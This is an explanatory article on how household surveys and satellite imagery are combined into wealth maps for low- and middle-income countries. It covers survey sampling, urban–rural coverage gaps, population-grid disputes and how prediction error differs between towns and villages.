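# Urban and rural coverage gaps in survey-trained prediction models for low- and middle-income countries

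## How survey data and satellite images are turned into wealth maps

A wealth map shows estimates of how well off people are in each small area of a country, including areas where no survey team has interviewed anyone. Governments and aid agencies use these maps in low- and middle-income countries, meaning those below the World Bank's high-income threshold. The estimates come from machine-learning models trained on household surveys, usually matched to satellite images, and the models' errors differ between towns and villages. It is easy to confuse how many surveyed examples a kind of place contributes, how accurate the predictions for it are, and whether its people lose aid as a result, but any of these can change without the others changing.

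The established way to make a poverty map, which analysts developed in the 1990s, combines a household survey with a census. *High-Resolution Poverty Maps in Sub-Saharan Africa* (Lee and Braithwaite, 2020) notes that countries typically hold a census once a decade, and some cannot afford even that. A ministry that wants to send cash to the poorest fifth of its districts may therefore have to rely on a census that is ten years old. A newer survey does not solve the problem alone, because it visits too few places. The main source of survey data is the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS), a programme that began in 1984 and that the US aid agency funded until 2025. *Micro-Estimates of Wealth for all Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (Chi, Fang and colleagues, 2021) reports that the most recent DHS survey in Nigeria reached only 13.8% of wards, the country's smallest administrative units. Togo's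 government surveys give representative figures only for five large regions.

Chi and colleagues' map has a wealth prediction for every Nigerian ward. With such a map, the ministry can calculate the population-weighted average of the predictions in each district and rank the districts from poorest to richest. Nigeria and Togo used these estimates to direct cash payments during the COVID-19 pandemic.

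A survey organisation samples small groups of households and interviews them. Statisticians condense each household's answers into a wealth score. Analysts then collect satellite images of the surveyed places, train a model to predict the scores from the images, and run the model on images of everywhere else.

### From interviews to a wealth score

The DHS samples clusters, each roughly a village or an urban neighbourhood, and interviews some of the households in each. *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps* (Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock, 2023) uses seven of these surveys, each with 20,000 to 60,000 households in 1,000 to 5,000 clusters. In the African surveys that Yeh, Perez and colleagues assembled for *Using publicly available satellite imagery and deep learning to understand economic well-being* (2020), the average cluster had about 26 interviewed households. The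 mean wealth of the interviewed households in a cluster becomes the label, the value that a model trains to predict. Because this mean is estimated from a small sample, some of what looks like model error is noise in the survey.

DHS interviewers do not collect the spending data from which economists usually calculate poverty. They ask about things that are quick to record: whether the household has a television, a bicycle or a car, what the floor is made of, where the water comes from, what kind of toilet there is. The DHS Program's *wealth index* page describes how a statistical procedure called principal components analysis turns these answers into one number. Each answer is first put on a common scale, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The household's score is then a weighted sum:

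score = w₁ × (asset 1) + w₂ × (asset 2) + … + wₖ × (asset k)

The procedure finds the weights that spread households' scores as widely as possible, holding the overall size of the weights fixed. Assets that tend to occur together, such as electricity, a refrigerator and a finished floor, get large weights. An asset that is as common in poor households as in rich ones gets a weight near zero. The DHS currently calculates separate urban and rural indexes and then combines them.

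A single index leaves out much of the variation in which assets households own. An index of this type that Aiken and colleagues built from twelve assets in a Mexican survey captured 34% of that variation. The index also does not measure spending. In the few African surveys that recorded both assets and consumption, Yeh and colleagues found that their asset index explained about half of the variation in consumption across villages.

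The standard DHS index also scores households only relative to others in the same survey. Lee and Braithwaite show that households with the same score in two countries can own quite different things, which is a serious problem for a model trained in one country and used to predict wealth in another. They instead use the International Wealth Index, which runs from 0 to 100 and applies the same asset weights everywhere. Yeh and colleagues solved the problem by pooling the households of all 23 countries before calculating the weights.

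### Who decides that a place is urban

Every cluster also carries an urban or rural tag, which is set by the country rather than the survey programme. In *Rural vs Urban definition* on the DHS user forum, the staff account Bridgette-DHS (2013) passed on a reply from Ruilin Ren, a sampling expert, who said that the surveys always adopt the country's own definition, which may be based on population size or infrastructure. A later reply, posted by Bridgette-DHS (2019) in *DHS 2014*, adds that the census office assigns the tag to each enumeration area, the small unit in which it counts people. A settlement that has grown into a town since the last census may therefore still be tagged rural.

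Rules for classifying areas as urban or rural differ a lot, and Aiken and colleagues describe two of them. Mexico's government calls a municipality rural if most of its people live in communities of fewer than 2,500. A rule for US survey areas allows a rural area to contain a place of nearly 20,000 people. An area where most people live in one town of 10,000 would be urban under the Mexican rule but could be rural under the US rule.

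The United Nations has long built its world totals from these national definitions. Its Department of Economic and Social Affairs acknowledges that their criteria vary considerably across countries and over time (UN DESA, 2025). The UN's latest estimates add a second series that applies one method everywhere. Under this method, 81% of the world's people live in cities and towns, compared with 58% under national definitions, according to EnviroNews Nigeria's *Global urban population far higher than reported, UN data show*. These differing definitions also complicate comparisons of urban and rural accuracy across countries, since "rural" in one country may cover settlements that another would call towns.

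### From images to numbers

The DHS publishes one location for each cluster, after shifting it at random by up to several kilometres to protect respondents' privacy. Analysts therefore use images of a large area around the published point. Yeh and colleagues used Landsat satellite images of a square 6.72 km (224 pixels) on each side, taking the median for each pixel over three years of cloud-free images. They also used images of the same area's lights at night.

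Each wealth score is paired with an image of about 50,000 pixels, and a national survey supplies perhaps a thousand scores, so the model needs a shorter description of each image. The numbers in that description are called features, and the main methods differ in where they come from.

*A Generalizable and Accessible Approach to Machine Learning with Global Satellite Imagery* (Rolf, Proctor and colleagues, 2020) introduced MOSAIKS, a relatively simple system for turning satellite images into numbers. The computer cuts several thousand tiny patches at random from a large pool of satellite images. It slides each patch across an image, records how closely the ground at every position resembles the patch, and averages the results into one number per patch. A patch containing a sharp edge between light and dark, for example, tends to produce a higher average over a dense town than over open pasture.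 The paper used 8,192 patches, so each image, about 1 km across, became a row of 8,192 numbers. This stage uses no wealth data and the patches stay fixed, so the same table of numbers can also be used to predict forest cover or road length.

Wealth enters in the next step, ridge regression. This is ordinary linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients. It looks for the coefficients β that minimise

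Σ (surveyed wealth − predicted wealth)² + λ Σ β²

The penalty matters because there are often more features than clusters. Aiken and colleagues used about 4,000 features, and six of their seven DHS countries had fewer than 1,600 clusters. Without a penalty, the regression could fit every training cluster exactly and still predict badly elsewhere. They set the penalty's strength, λ, by repeatedly holding out part of the training data and choosing the value that gave the best predictions for the held-out data.

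A convolutional neural network also slides filters across an image, but training changes the filters. Yeh and colleagues started their network for daytime images with filters that other researchers had trained to sort ordinary photographs. The network predicts the wealth of a batch of clusters, and the training program compares the predictions with the labels and adjusts the filters slightly to reduce the error. After many passes through the data, some of the filters respond to urban areas and others to farmland, water or desert, although nobody specified these categories beforehand.

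The trained network needs far more computing than the ridge regression and is only slightly more accurate. Rolf and colleagues tried both methods on seven prediction tasks in the United States. The network took 7.9 hours per task on a specialised cloud machine, while the ridge regression took under seven minutes on a desktop workstation. The network's R-squared, a measure of accuracy explained below, was higher by an average of 0.04. MOSAIKS left about half of the variation in income unexplained, and the tasks that were hard for it were also hard for the networks, which suggests that part of the limit lies in what a satellite can photograph. The American data included tens of thousands of labelled images, so the comparison applies only loosely to a country with a thousand clusters. The lower computing requirement is still a good reason to study the simple method, and *Mapping on a Budget*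 (2025) uses MOSAIKS as representative of what agencies in developing countries are likely to run.

Some maps combine images with other data. Chi and colleagues added data on mobile networks and Facebook use, and half of their model's ten most important features concerned connectivity. Lee and Braithwaite added road lengths and distances to schools, hospitals and markets from OpenStreetMap, a public map that volunteers edit. Named features such as road length also let officials and residents check the reasons for an estimate, as University of Edinburgh's *Using Earth Observation and Machine Learning for poverty mapping* explains, whereas they can hardly do so with 8,192 random patches.

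### Measuring accuracy

To test a model, analysts hold back some surveyed clusters, train the model on the rest, and compare its predictions for the held-back clusters with their surveyed wealth. Aiken and colleagues held back a random quarter of the clusters and repeated this 100 times. Two measures are common in this literature, and an example with five invented villages shows both.

| Village | Surveyed wealth | Predicted wealth | Surveyed rank | Predicted rank |
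|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 20 | 30 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 30 | 25 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 40 | 35 | 4 | 4 |
| E | 50 | 40 | 5 | 5 |

R-squared compares the model's squared errors with those from predicting the average wealth for every village. The average here is 30, and predicting it everywhere gives squared errors of 400, 100, 0, 100 and 400, which add up to 1,000. The model's squared errors are 100, 100, 25, 25 and 100, which add up to 350. R-squared is 1 − 350/1,000 = 0.65, so the model is usually said to explain 65% of the variation in wealth. A perfect model scores 1, and one no better than predicting the average scores 0.

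Spearman's rank correlation uses only the order of the values. It runs from −1, for a reversed order, to 1, for an identical one. The model has swapped B and C, so each is one rank off. For n villages with rank differences d and no ties, the correlation is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), which here is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9.

Predictions can have a high rank correlation but a low R-squared. Adding 20 to every prediction leaves the order unchanged, so the rank correlation is still 0.9, but R-squared drops to −1.35, which is worse than predicting the average for every village. A programme that pays the poorest fifth of places needs only the correct order, while one that pays every place below a fixed line also needs accurate levels. Even when both scores are good, a programme can miss a particular poor village. With money for two villages, a programme using the original predictions would pay A and C, and B,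 the second poorest, would get nothing.

Aiken and colleagues studied the United States and nine countries that were low- or middle-income at the time of the study. Across the ten countries, average R-squared ranged from 0.47 in the Philippines to 0.70 in Colombia, and rank correlations ranged from 0.71 to 0.83.

### Early maps and present accuracy

Economists were already using night lights as a rough guide to economic activity when Jean, Burke and colleagues (2016) turned to daytime images in *Combining satellite imagery and machine learning to predict poverty*. Surveys provided too few labels to train a neural network directly, so they first trained one to predict night lights, which are available worldwide, from daytime images. They then used the network's features in a ridge regression to predict surveyed wealth. Separate models for five African countries explained 55 to 75% of the variation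 in asset wealth. Yeh and colleagues (2020) trained a model directly on wealth in 19,669 survey clusters, and it explained about 70% of the variation in countries it had not trained on. Chi and colleagues (2022) expanded beyond Africa, training on surveys from 56 countries and predicting wealth in 135 countries for 19.1 million grid cells, each 2.4 km wide.

Reported accuracy has stayed in a similar range since. In *Beyond Point Predictions*, Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues (2026) compiled eight papers in August 2026, dating back to 2016, and found R-squared values from 0.56 to 0.76, with the highest from 2023. Pettersson and colleagues' own model, trained on roughly 70,000 African clusters, reaches 0.75. A MOSAIKS model and Yeh and colleagues' neural network both reach 0.67.

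I would not read this list as a ranking, and Pettersson and colleagues warn against doing so, since the papers differ in data, inputs and assumptions. The list also gives only one figure per paper, though the papers often report several. Chi and colleagues, for instance, are listed at 0.56, the low end of the 0.56 to 0.70 they report under different tests. Lee and Braithwaite, who are not among the eight, report averages of 0.88 within countries and 0.86 across them, but they prepared their training data in an unusual way, using each cluster's surveyed wealth to narrow down which nearby settlements it might be.

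Even at the upper end of the range, predictions can be far off for any one place. With an R-squared of 0.75, Pettersson and colleagues typically need a range almost 29 points wide on the 100-point index to be 90% sure that it contains a neighbourhood's true wealth. These accuracy scores all come from surveyed places, because other places have no survey data to compare with the predictions.

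## Which places household surveys reach and which they miss

Survey statisticians choose places to estimate averages for a country and its regions, and those places later become a model's training examples. A sample can contain far more of some kinds of place than their population would suggest and still give good averages, because weights correct for the imbalance. Weights cannot correct for people who had no chance of selection, such as those in a settlement missing from the list from which places are sampled.

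### How survey offices choose households

A survey office starts from a sampling frame, a list of places that is supposed to cover the whole population. In its *Demographic and Health Survey Sampling and Household Listing Manual* (2012), ICF International, the contractor that ran the DHS, recommends using the enumeration areas from a recent census. The office then divides the list into strata, which it samples separately. DHS surveys typically separate the urban and rural parts of every region, so Nigeria's 36 states and its capital territory make 74 strata. Kenya's 47 counties make 92 strata rather than 94 because Nairobi and Mombasa have no rural part, according to the Kenya National Bureau of Statistics in *Kenya Demographic and Health Survey 2022* (2024).

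The office then draws enumeration areas at random within each stratum. An area's chance is proportional to its size on the list, so one with 200 households is twice as likely to enter the sample as one with 100. The chosen areas become the survey's clusters. Staff visit each cluster and list every occupied household, and the office picks a fixed number of them at random, 25 in Kenya's 2022 survey and 30 in Nigeria's latest. A household's overall chance of selection is

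(clusters drawn × area's households on the frame ÷ stratum's households on the frame) × (households picked ÷ households that staff listed)

Suppose a stratum has 100,000 households, and the office draws 50 clusters and picks 25 households in each. An area of 200 households has a 10% chance of selection, and each household in it then has a 12.5% chance, or 1.25% overall. In an area of 100 households, the chances are 5% and 25%, which also gives 1.25%. Each interviewed household therefore represents 80 households, and this number, the inverse of 1.25%, is its weight.

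If the larger area has doubled to 400 households since the census, its chance of selection is still 10% because the frame is out of date, but each household's chance of selection within it falls to 6.25%. The household weight rises to 160, which keeps the survey's averages correct over many possible samples. The training set has no such correction, because a cluster supplies one label whether its households have a weight of 80 or 160. Fast-growing places on an old list therefore supply fewer labels than their current population warrants.

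Statisticians also raise the weights to make up for households that do not respond. In ICF's experience, urban and richer households respond less often, but the difference can be small. In Kenya, the response rate was 96% in urban areas and 99% in rural ones.

### Why a sound survey can be a lopsided training set

Chances of selection also differ between strata by design. The precision of an estimate depends mainly on the number of interviews and very little on the fraction of the population interviewed. Halving the relative error takes four times as many interviews. ICF International advises completing at least 800 interviews with women in each region that needs separate estimates of fertility or child mortality. A proportional sample would include far fewer women from a small region, so the survey office oversamples it.

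ICF's manual includes a worked example with 15,000 interviews in 11 regions. Region 2 has 2.6% of the population, while Region 11, which is entirely urban, has 18.7%.

| Interviews | Proportional sample | After oversampling small regions |
|---|---|---|
| Region 2, urban | 122 | 386 |
| Region 2, rural | 262 | 636 |
| Region 11, all urban | 2,803 | 1,680 |
| Whole country, urban | 6,339 | 6,399 |
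| Whole country, rural | 8,660 | 8,602 |

The designers wanted at least 1,000 interviews in every region, and they raised the urban share elsewhere to make up for the cut in region 11. The national urban-rural balance hardly changes, but the mix of towns changes a great deal, with region 11's share of urban interviews falling from 44% to 26%. If region 11 were a capital city, a training set drawn from this sample would have the right proportion of urban places but too few from the capital, and checking only the national urban share would not reveal the shortage.

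In a hypothetical country, one-fifth of people live in towns, where average wealth is 60, and four-fifths live in villages, where it is 30, so the national average is 36. The survey office samples 50 urban and 50 rural clusters to get equally good figures for both. A model that ignores the survey weights treats all 100 clusters equally, and their unweighted average is 45. The survey's published figure is correct because it gives each urban cluster a weight of 0.4 and each rural cluster a weight of 1.6, which brings the average back to 36.

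The ridge regression described earlier adds up squared errors, counting every cluster once. Half of the terms in that sum come from towns, where a fifth of the people live. Without images, the model would predict 45 for every place. Images let it separate most towns from most villages, which removes much of the problem, but its predictions are still skewed towards the urban examples where the two look alike. The analyst could correct the balance by multiplying each squared error by the cluster's weight, so that a village counts 1.6 times, but this would add no information about other kinds of village.

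Weights from different surveys also do not combine directly. Statisticians usually rescale them to average one within each survey, and Nigeria's National Population Commission, in *Demographic and Health Survey 2024* (2025), cautions that such weights are not valid for pooled data. Kenya and Nigeria each sampled about 42,000 households, so in a pooled training set with the published weights, the two countries would count about equally, although Nigeria has several times as many people. Many wealth maps pool surveys from dozens of countries, so anyone who wants to use the weights in training must first undo the rescaling.

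### Urban and rural cluster counts

Counts from Kenya and Nigeria do not show a general pattern of surveys undersampling rural places, though writers on wealth maps sometimes assume one. The Nigerian figures come from The DHS Program for 2023–24 and, for two smaller malaria surveys, from IHSN, an international catalogue of household surveys.

| Survey | Urban clusters | Rural clusters | Rural share |
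|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya DHS, 2022 | 666 | 1,026 | 61% |
| Nigeria DHS, 2023–24 | 701 | 699 | 50% |
| Nigeria malaria survey, 2015 | 138 | 195 | 59% |
| Nigeria malaria survey, 2021 | 195 | 373 | 66% |

Rural clusters are the majority in three of the four surveys. Whether a survey underrepresents rural areas depends on how their share of clusters compares with their share of the population, using the same definition of "rural" for both. In Kenya's survey, 61% of clusters are rural, so it underrepresents rural areas if more than 61% of Kenyans live in areas that the census office calls rural.

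The Nigerian rows show how much a sample's urban–rural balance depends on survey design. The rural share rose from 59% to 66% and then fell to 50% within three years, which is too fast to be explained by people moving to towns. The 2015 survey took nine clusters from every state, regardless of its size. The 2023–24 DHS sampled the urban and rural parts of each state separately to give reliable figures for both. A model trained on the 2021 survey would have almost two rural examples for each urban one, compared with equal numbers for a model trained on the 2023–24 DHS. Describing a map's training data only as "Nigerian survey data" therefore leaves out its urban–rural balance.

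Travel costs can also reduce the number of rural clusters relative to urban ones. In eight surveys that ICF lists, adding a cluster cost the same as 10 to 52 extra interviews, which helps explain why national surveys have so few clusters. Distances are greater in the countryside, so ICF recommends 25 to 30 women per rural cluster and 20 to 25 per urban one. At those rates, 3,000 interviews produce 100 to 120 rural labels or 120 to 150 urban ones. The rural labels are fewer but less noisy, because each averages over more households. Kenya and Nigeria avoided this imbalance by selecting the same number of households in every cluster.

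All these numbers describe coverage only. How far thin coverage raises a model's error is a separate question, which the next section takes up.

### People whom weights cannot restore

Weighting works only if every household had some chance of selection. A sampled household that had a 1 in 200 chance can represent 200 households, but weighting cannot account for households that had no chance, and no one can tell from the survey data alone that they are missing.

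Old census lists are the most common source of coverage gaps. Nigeria's 2015 malaria survey drew its clusters from the 2006 census. Ghana's 2022 DHS used a list based on the 2021 census, according to the World Bank's survey catalogue. Nigeria's two most recent surveys also did better than the 2015 survey because they used new maps that officials had drawn for a planned census.

The household listing corrects some of the errors from an old census, but only inside the areas that the statistics office has already selected. If a new informal settlement grows up inside an enumeration area that had 50 households at the last census, the area's chance of selection is still based on 50 households, however crowded it has become. If the settlement grows on land that the census mapped as empty, or outside every mapped boundary, its residents have no chance of selection. Such settlements often form on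 the edges of towns, so an old list tends to miss the urban poor in particular, and a sample with many urban clusters may still include very few from new informal settlements.

Household surveys can miss nomadic people because they start from fixed places. ICF tells listing teams to number only occupied homes, and to include an absent family only if neighbours confirm that it will be back before the interviews. A herding family that is away for the season therefore does not get a number. If a family is present for the listing but moves before the interview, the interviewer records its dwelling as vacant. Interviewers found 8% of selected households unoccupied in Kenya and 2% in Nigeria, but these figures include homes that were empty for any reason, so they cannot be used to count nomads. Surveys also exclude some groups on purpose, as Nigeria's did with people in hotels, barracks and prisons.

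Conflict removes places from surveys both before and during fieldwork. ICF lets survey offices exclude areas in advance because of violence or extreme inaccessibility, and advises them to exclude one coherent territory rather than scattered patches, so that users know what the results cover. During fieldwork for Nigeria's 2023–24 survey, insecurity prevented interviews in 20 of the 1,400 clusters, according to The DHS Program. These made up 1.4% of the national sample, but ten were in Zamfara, a north-western state. The average Nigerian state had about 38 clusters, so Zamfara may have lost around a quarter of its sample.

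Surveys usually correct for lost clusters by raising the weights of the others in the same stratum. If a stratum has 20 clusters and interviewers reach 15, each of the 15 counts for a third more. This keeps the stratum's share of the national average right, but it assumes that the places too dangerous to visit resemble the ones next to them. They may well be poorer, because fighting can destroy homes and livestock. A model trained on the same survey has no labels from these places, but satellites still photograph them, so the finished map gives them wealth estimates that look as definite as any others.

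### The end of the DHS Program

Some countries have no recent survey, and their number is likely to grow. The US government ended its support for the DHS in January 2025, cancelling a contract worth about $237 million that would have run until 2029. The programme had carried out more than 450 surveys in over 90 countries. *Written evidence* (Abdel Ghany, 2026), submitted to a committee of the British parliament and covering the period up to 31 August 2026, reports that the cancellation affected about 60 planned surveys, including surveys in 25 countries where work had already begun. Abdel Ghany is a demographic researcher at Oxford who uses the data and has no ties to the programme.

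For the first half of 2025, the programme's website stayed online and registered users could still access existing data, but nobody could request data for a new project. Some researchers shared datasets without permission because they feared that the archive would disappear. In July 2025 the Gates Foundation gave ICF an emergency grant of $39 million, which lasts until June 2028, and Bloomberg Philanthropies added $4 million. The total is less than a fifth of the cancelled contract. The money keeps the archive open and pays for finishing interrupted surveys in fewer than 15 priority countries. Data collection everywhere else has stopped, as have training for national survey offices, technical support and research on methods.

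In May 2026 ICF asked for proposals to host copies of the archive, but Abdel Ghany doubts whether the company has the legal rights its request implied. A United Nations task force has surveyed countries about their needs and reportedly plans to publish a report on long-term solutions in March 2027. At the end of August the programme was still looking for new donors, and no organisation had clear authority over its future.

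The US cuts will affect wealth maps slowly, because the survey archive still exists and Kenya and Nigeria finished their fieldwork before the cuts. But as new images arrive, the survey labels will grow out of date. A model that matches 2028 images with 2022 interviews relies on the link between roofs, roads and wealth having stayed the same. The cuts also hit censuses, according to Abdel Ghany, so a country can lose both its next survey and the up-to-date list from which any replacement survey would draw its clusters. Some national offices will run their own surveys, and Abdel Ghany sees a strong case for cheaper, country-led collection. But if these surveys use different questions, their wealth scores will be harder to combine with the old ones.

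### The dispute over population grids

When the census list is old or missing, survey planners can instead use a population grid, a map of small squares, often 100 metres or 1 km wide, with an estimated number of residents in each. Its makers divide the census total for each administrative area among the squares, usually with the help of satellite data on buildings or night lights. Where no census frame exists, ICF International accepts a similar list, a gridded satellite map with an estimated number of structures in each square. Population grids also matter when averaging a model's wealth predictions across a district, because the average depends on how many people live in each part.

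Láng-Ritter, Keskinen and Tenkanen (2025), in *Global gridded population datasets systematically underrepresent rural population*, tested five grids in an unusual way. Dam builders have to resettle the people whose land they flood, and national authorities report how many they moved. The researchers took 307 reservoirs in 35 countries, laid each one's outline over the grid for a date five to nine years before the dam's completion, and added up the people whom the grid placed inside. The outlines were on average 18.8% smaller than the reported reservoirs, so they multiplied each result by 1.23. They then compared the totals:

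bias = (people in the grid − people resettled) ÷ people resettled

All five grids fell far short, with a bias of −53% for WorldPop, −65% for GWP, −67% for GRUMP, −68% for LandScan and −84% for GHS-POP. WorldPop's bias shrank from about −80% in maps for 2000 to −32% in maps for 2010, the last year with data. All five grids depend on censuses, and the paper suggests that incomplete rural censuses are the most likely root cause. ScienceAlert wrote that billions of people could be uncounted.

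Two groups of researchers dispute this. Uhl, Thomson and colleagues, in *Reply to*, a preprint from December 2025, argue that the grids counted these people but put them in the wrong place. Grid makers assume that lakes and rivers don't move. If a recent water map shows a reservoir, the method puts nobody there, even in a grid for a year when the valley still had villages, and assigns the villagers to nearby squares. That would produce large shortfalls at new reservoirs and almost nowhere else. They estimate that this affects less than 2% of the world's rural population. The team includes grid makers, among them the director of WorldPop, so they know the methods well but also have a stake in the answer.

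In *Billions uncounted*, Koebe, Letouzé and colleagues (2026) raise six objections of varying strength. Their objection about timing is a good one. At Brombachsee in Germany, the authorities bought the settlements soon after planning began, almost 30 years before completion, so the residents had left by the date of the grid but still counted as resettled. Their objection about small numbers is weaker. About 13 people lived at another German site, where an error of five or six is large as a percentage, but the headline bias is calculated from totals across all sites, and a site with 13 residents barely changes it. They also object that the factor of 1.23 suggests a poor match between outlines and headcounts. That may be so, but the factor raises the grid totals, so the shortfall would have been larger without it.

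The most damaging objection concerns China, which has 203 of the 307 sites. Láng-Ritter and colleagues repeated the analysis without China and called the results very similar. But Koebe and colleagues point out that excluding China shrank GRUMP's bias from −67% to −12% and increased WorldPop's from −53% to −71%. Láng-Ritter and colleagues' recommendation of WorldPop as the least biased grid therefore does not hold outside China, and neither does their claim that even the best grid misses half of the rural people.

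Before either critique appeared, a reviewer objected that the study stretched results from small flooded areas to rural areas as a whole. The authors replied, in the *Peer Review File* (2025), that the residents had no connection with a reservoir and simply lived where one was later built. They added that the sites vary widely in size, density and altitude, but conceded that the sample is not representative. This reply answers the complaint that people beside reservoirs are unusual, though dam valleys still differ from other countryside in terrain and closeness to water. It does not address the problem of later water maps.

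Some of the critics' evidence is weaker than it first seems. WorldPop reports that the differences between the grids largely disappear when the comparison includes another five kilometres around each reservoir. This is good evidence that the grids place the same people in different squares, but it cannot show that the census counted everyone. The grids share census data, so they would agree even if all of them were too low. Láng-Ritter and colleagues cannot show that the census missed people either, because their comparison does not separate census errors from placement errors.

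Evidence from elsewhere suggests that population grids also misplace people away from reservoirs. *Mapping the world population one building at a time* (2017) compared settlement maps with known buildings and found that in one rural test area the map behind GHS-POP had detected 4% of them, while a newer map had detected 84%. Koebe and colleagues explain that when a map misses a hamlet, the method typically assigns its residents to the nearest larger settlement. *Scaling and Population Loss in Mexican Urban Centres* (2025) found that GHS-POP overestimated the population in the centre of Mexican cities and underestimated it in outlying and peri-urban areas. On this evidence, the grids tend to place people from scattered settlements in denser ones. The claim that half of the world's rural people are uncounted has little support, and the size of any census undercount is still unknown.

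A population grid that puts people in the wrong places can distort a wealth map even if every district total is right. For example, a district might have 6,000 people in a town, where average wealth is 50, and 4,000 in villages, where it is 20. If the grid puts 2,000 of the villagers in the town, the district's average wealth appears to be 44 instead of 38. The error also affects the sample when a survey office draws clusters from the grid. Villages with too few people on the map are sampled too rarely, and a hamlet in a square marked as empty can never be sampled, so it provides no training label.

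## What happens where training examples are few or absent

A shortage of labels harms predictions less when a model can learn more from other places. If roofs and roads indicate wealth in the same way in towns and villages, urban survey clusters also help to predict rural wealth, and a few dozen rural clusters may be enough. If satellite images show little of what makes one village richer than another, predictions may have large errors even with thousands of rural clusters. In a country with no clusters, predictions depend entirely on what the model has learned elsewhere.

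### How error falls as examples are added

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, proposed a formula that separates these effects. For a group g, such as rural places, it is

error of group g ≈ σ² × n_g^(−p) + τ² × n^(−q) + δ

The error is the average loss on new members of the group, such as the average squared difference between predicted and surveyed wealth. The number of training examples is n_g for the group and n for all groups together. Only the group's own examples reduce the first term, and σ² sets its size while p sets how fast it shrinks. The second term shrinks as the whole training set grows, with τ² setting its size and q its rate. The floor, δ, is the error that would remain however large the training set became. All five constants can differ between groups.

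A simple case from the paper shows why the number of examples from a group matters separately from the total. Suppose wealth rises with certain image features at the same rate in towns and villages, but towns start from a higher level. Every cluster helps to estimate the rate, but only rural clusters help to estimate the rural starting level. With n training clusters, n_g of them rural, the squared error for rural areas is the variance of the label noise multiplied by 1 + 1/n_g plus a small amount that shrinks as n grows.

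Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to five datasets, each with two groups: photographs of animals and vehicles, images of skin lesions from older and younger patients, reviews of history and fantasy books, records of online students with more and less education, and US census records of women and men. They trained models on many subsets with different values of n_g and n, measured each group's error on held-out data, and estimated the formula's constants by least squares. None of the datasets concerns poverty or satellite images, so the formula applies to wealth maps only by analogy.

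The relative importance of a group's own examples and the size of the whole training set varied a lot. For the photographs, error depended almost entirely on the group's own examples and fell roughly with the square root of their number. For the book reviews, the size of the whole training set mattered more. Images from younger patients did little to improve predictions for patients aged 55 and over, but predictions for younger patients did improve as the total grew. In most of the datasets, the average error over the whole population hardly changed across a wide range of mixes, but the errors for separate groups could change considerably, so a model with a low average error can still predict poorly for one group.

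The fitted constants are uncertain, and Rolf and colleagues warn against reading them literally. The floor was 0.41 stars on a five-star scale for history reviews and almost zero for fantasy reviews, but the fantasy estimate had a standard deviation of 0.72, so the two floors may not differ.

### When more rural data helps

Suppose, with invented numbers, that rural places have a floor of 0.30 and a first term of 2 ÷ √n_g (σ² = 2 and p = ½). This example omits the term for total training set size to keep the arithmetic simple.

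| Rural examples | First term | Floor | Rural error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 400 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 1,600 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

Going from 100 to 400 clusters cuts the error by 0.10, but the next 1,200 clusters cut it by only 0.05, because halving the first term always takes four times as many clusters. A survey with 1,026 rural clusters, as in Kenya, would have an error of 0.36, and doubling its rural sample would reduce it to 0.34. Reaching 0.31 would take 40,000 rural clusters, about twice the total number of urban and rural clusters that Yeh and colleagues pooled from 23 countries.

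If towns have a lower floor of 0.20 and the same first term, 400 clusters of each kind give an error of 0.30 in towns and 0.40 in villages, so accuracy differs even though coverage is equal. With 100 urban and 1,600 rural clusters, the error is instead higher in towns, at 0.40 compared with 0.35 in villages. The size of a gap therefore does not show whether more interviews would close it.

An analyst can gauge whether more rural clusters would help by training on a quarter of the existing ones, then half, then all of them. If the rural error is still falling when all the clusters are used, more will probably help. If it has levelled off, most of the remaining error is the part that more clusters can't remove. Forecasting far beyond the existing sample is risky, though. When Rolf and colleagues used 5,000 book reviews to plan a training set of 40,000, the recommended share for one genre ranged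 from almost zero to 82% across ten attempts.

A floor on prediction error can come from noise in the labels or from information missing from the inputs, such as whether households own refrigerators. Better images or more interviews per cluster could lower it, but adding more clusters of the same kind could not.

Records of police stops in New York appear to be a real case of this. In *WILDS*, a collection of datasets for testing models under changed conditions, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) studied models that predicted whether someone police had stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon had one. Black and Hispanic pedestrians made up more than 90% of the stops, yet the predictions were worst for them. Training models specifically on the worst-served groups did not reduce the disparities. The researchers suggest that the records were noisier for some groups, possibly because of biased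 policing.

Extra data can also make predictions worse, which the formula does not allow for. Rolf and colleagues found an example in skin images from several medical studies. The largest study supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images and contained only benign lesions. Leaving it out improved predictions for the other studies, raising the chance that a malignant image ranks above a benign one from 0.890 to 0.905.

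*When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) reports that a group's share of the training data matters greatly in some cases and not at all in others, and links the difference to how clearly a model's internal features separate the groups. Where the features overlap, examples from one group can plausibly stand in for examples from the other. Towns and villages look quite different from above, which is a reason to expect the balance to matter for wealth maps, but only testing could confirm it.

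### Countries outside the training set

For a country without a survey, n_g is zero and the formula can't be used, because its first term becomes infinite. Rolf and colleagues assume a minimum number of examples from each group, between 50 and 2,500 in their fits, and make no claim about smaller numbers. Researchers instead measure the loss of accuracy by leaving surveyed countries out of the training set and testing the model on them.

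PovertyMap, one of the ten tasks in WILDS, tests models on countries absent from their training data. It uses Yeh and colleagues' images and surveys, which cover 19,669 clusters in 23 African countries from 2009 to 2016. The benchmark divides the countries in five different ways, called folds. In each fold, about 10,000 clusters from 13 or 14 countries form the training set, and about 4,000 clusters from four or five other countries form the main test set. Researchers use another four or five countries to choose settings, such as when to stop training, so that they don't tune the model to the test countries. The benchmark also holds back about 1,000 clusters from the training countries for testing, so researchers can compare the same model's performance in familiar and new countries.

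Both scores use Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely predicted and surveyed wealth follow a straight line. Like the rank correlation, it runs from −1 to 1 and does not change if every prediction is too high by the same amount. For the five invented villages earlier, it is 0.9, although their R-squared is only 0.65. The first score is the correlation over all clusters. The second is the lower of the correlation among urban clusters and the correlation among rural clusters. Koh and colleagues report this second score because a model can get much of its overall score just by telling towns from villages.

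Standard training minimises the average squared error over the training clusters and ignores which country each one came from. With a convolutional network, it gave these averages over the five folds:

| Correlation | Familiar countries | New countries |
|---|---|---|
| All clusters | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Urban clusters only | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Rural clusters only | 0.57 | 0.46 |
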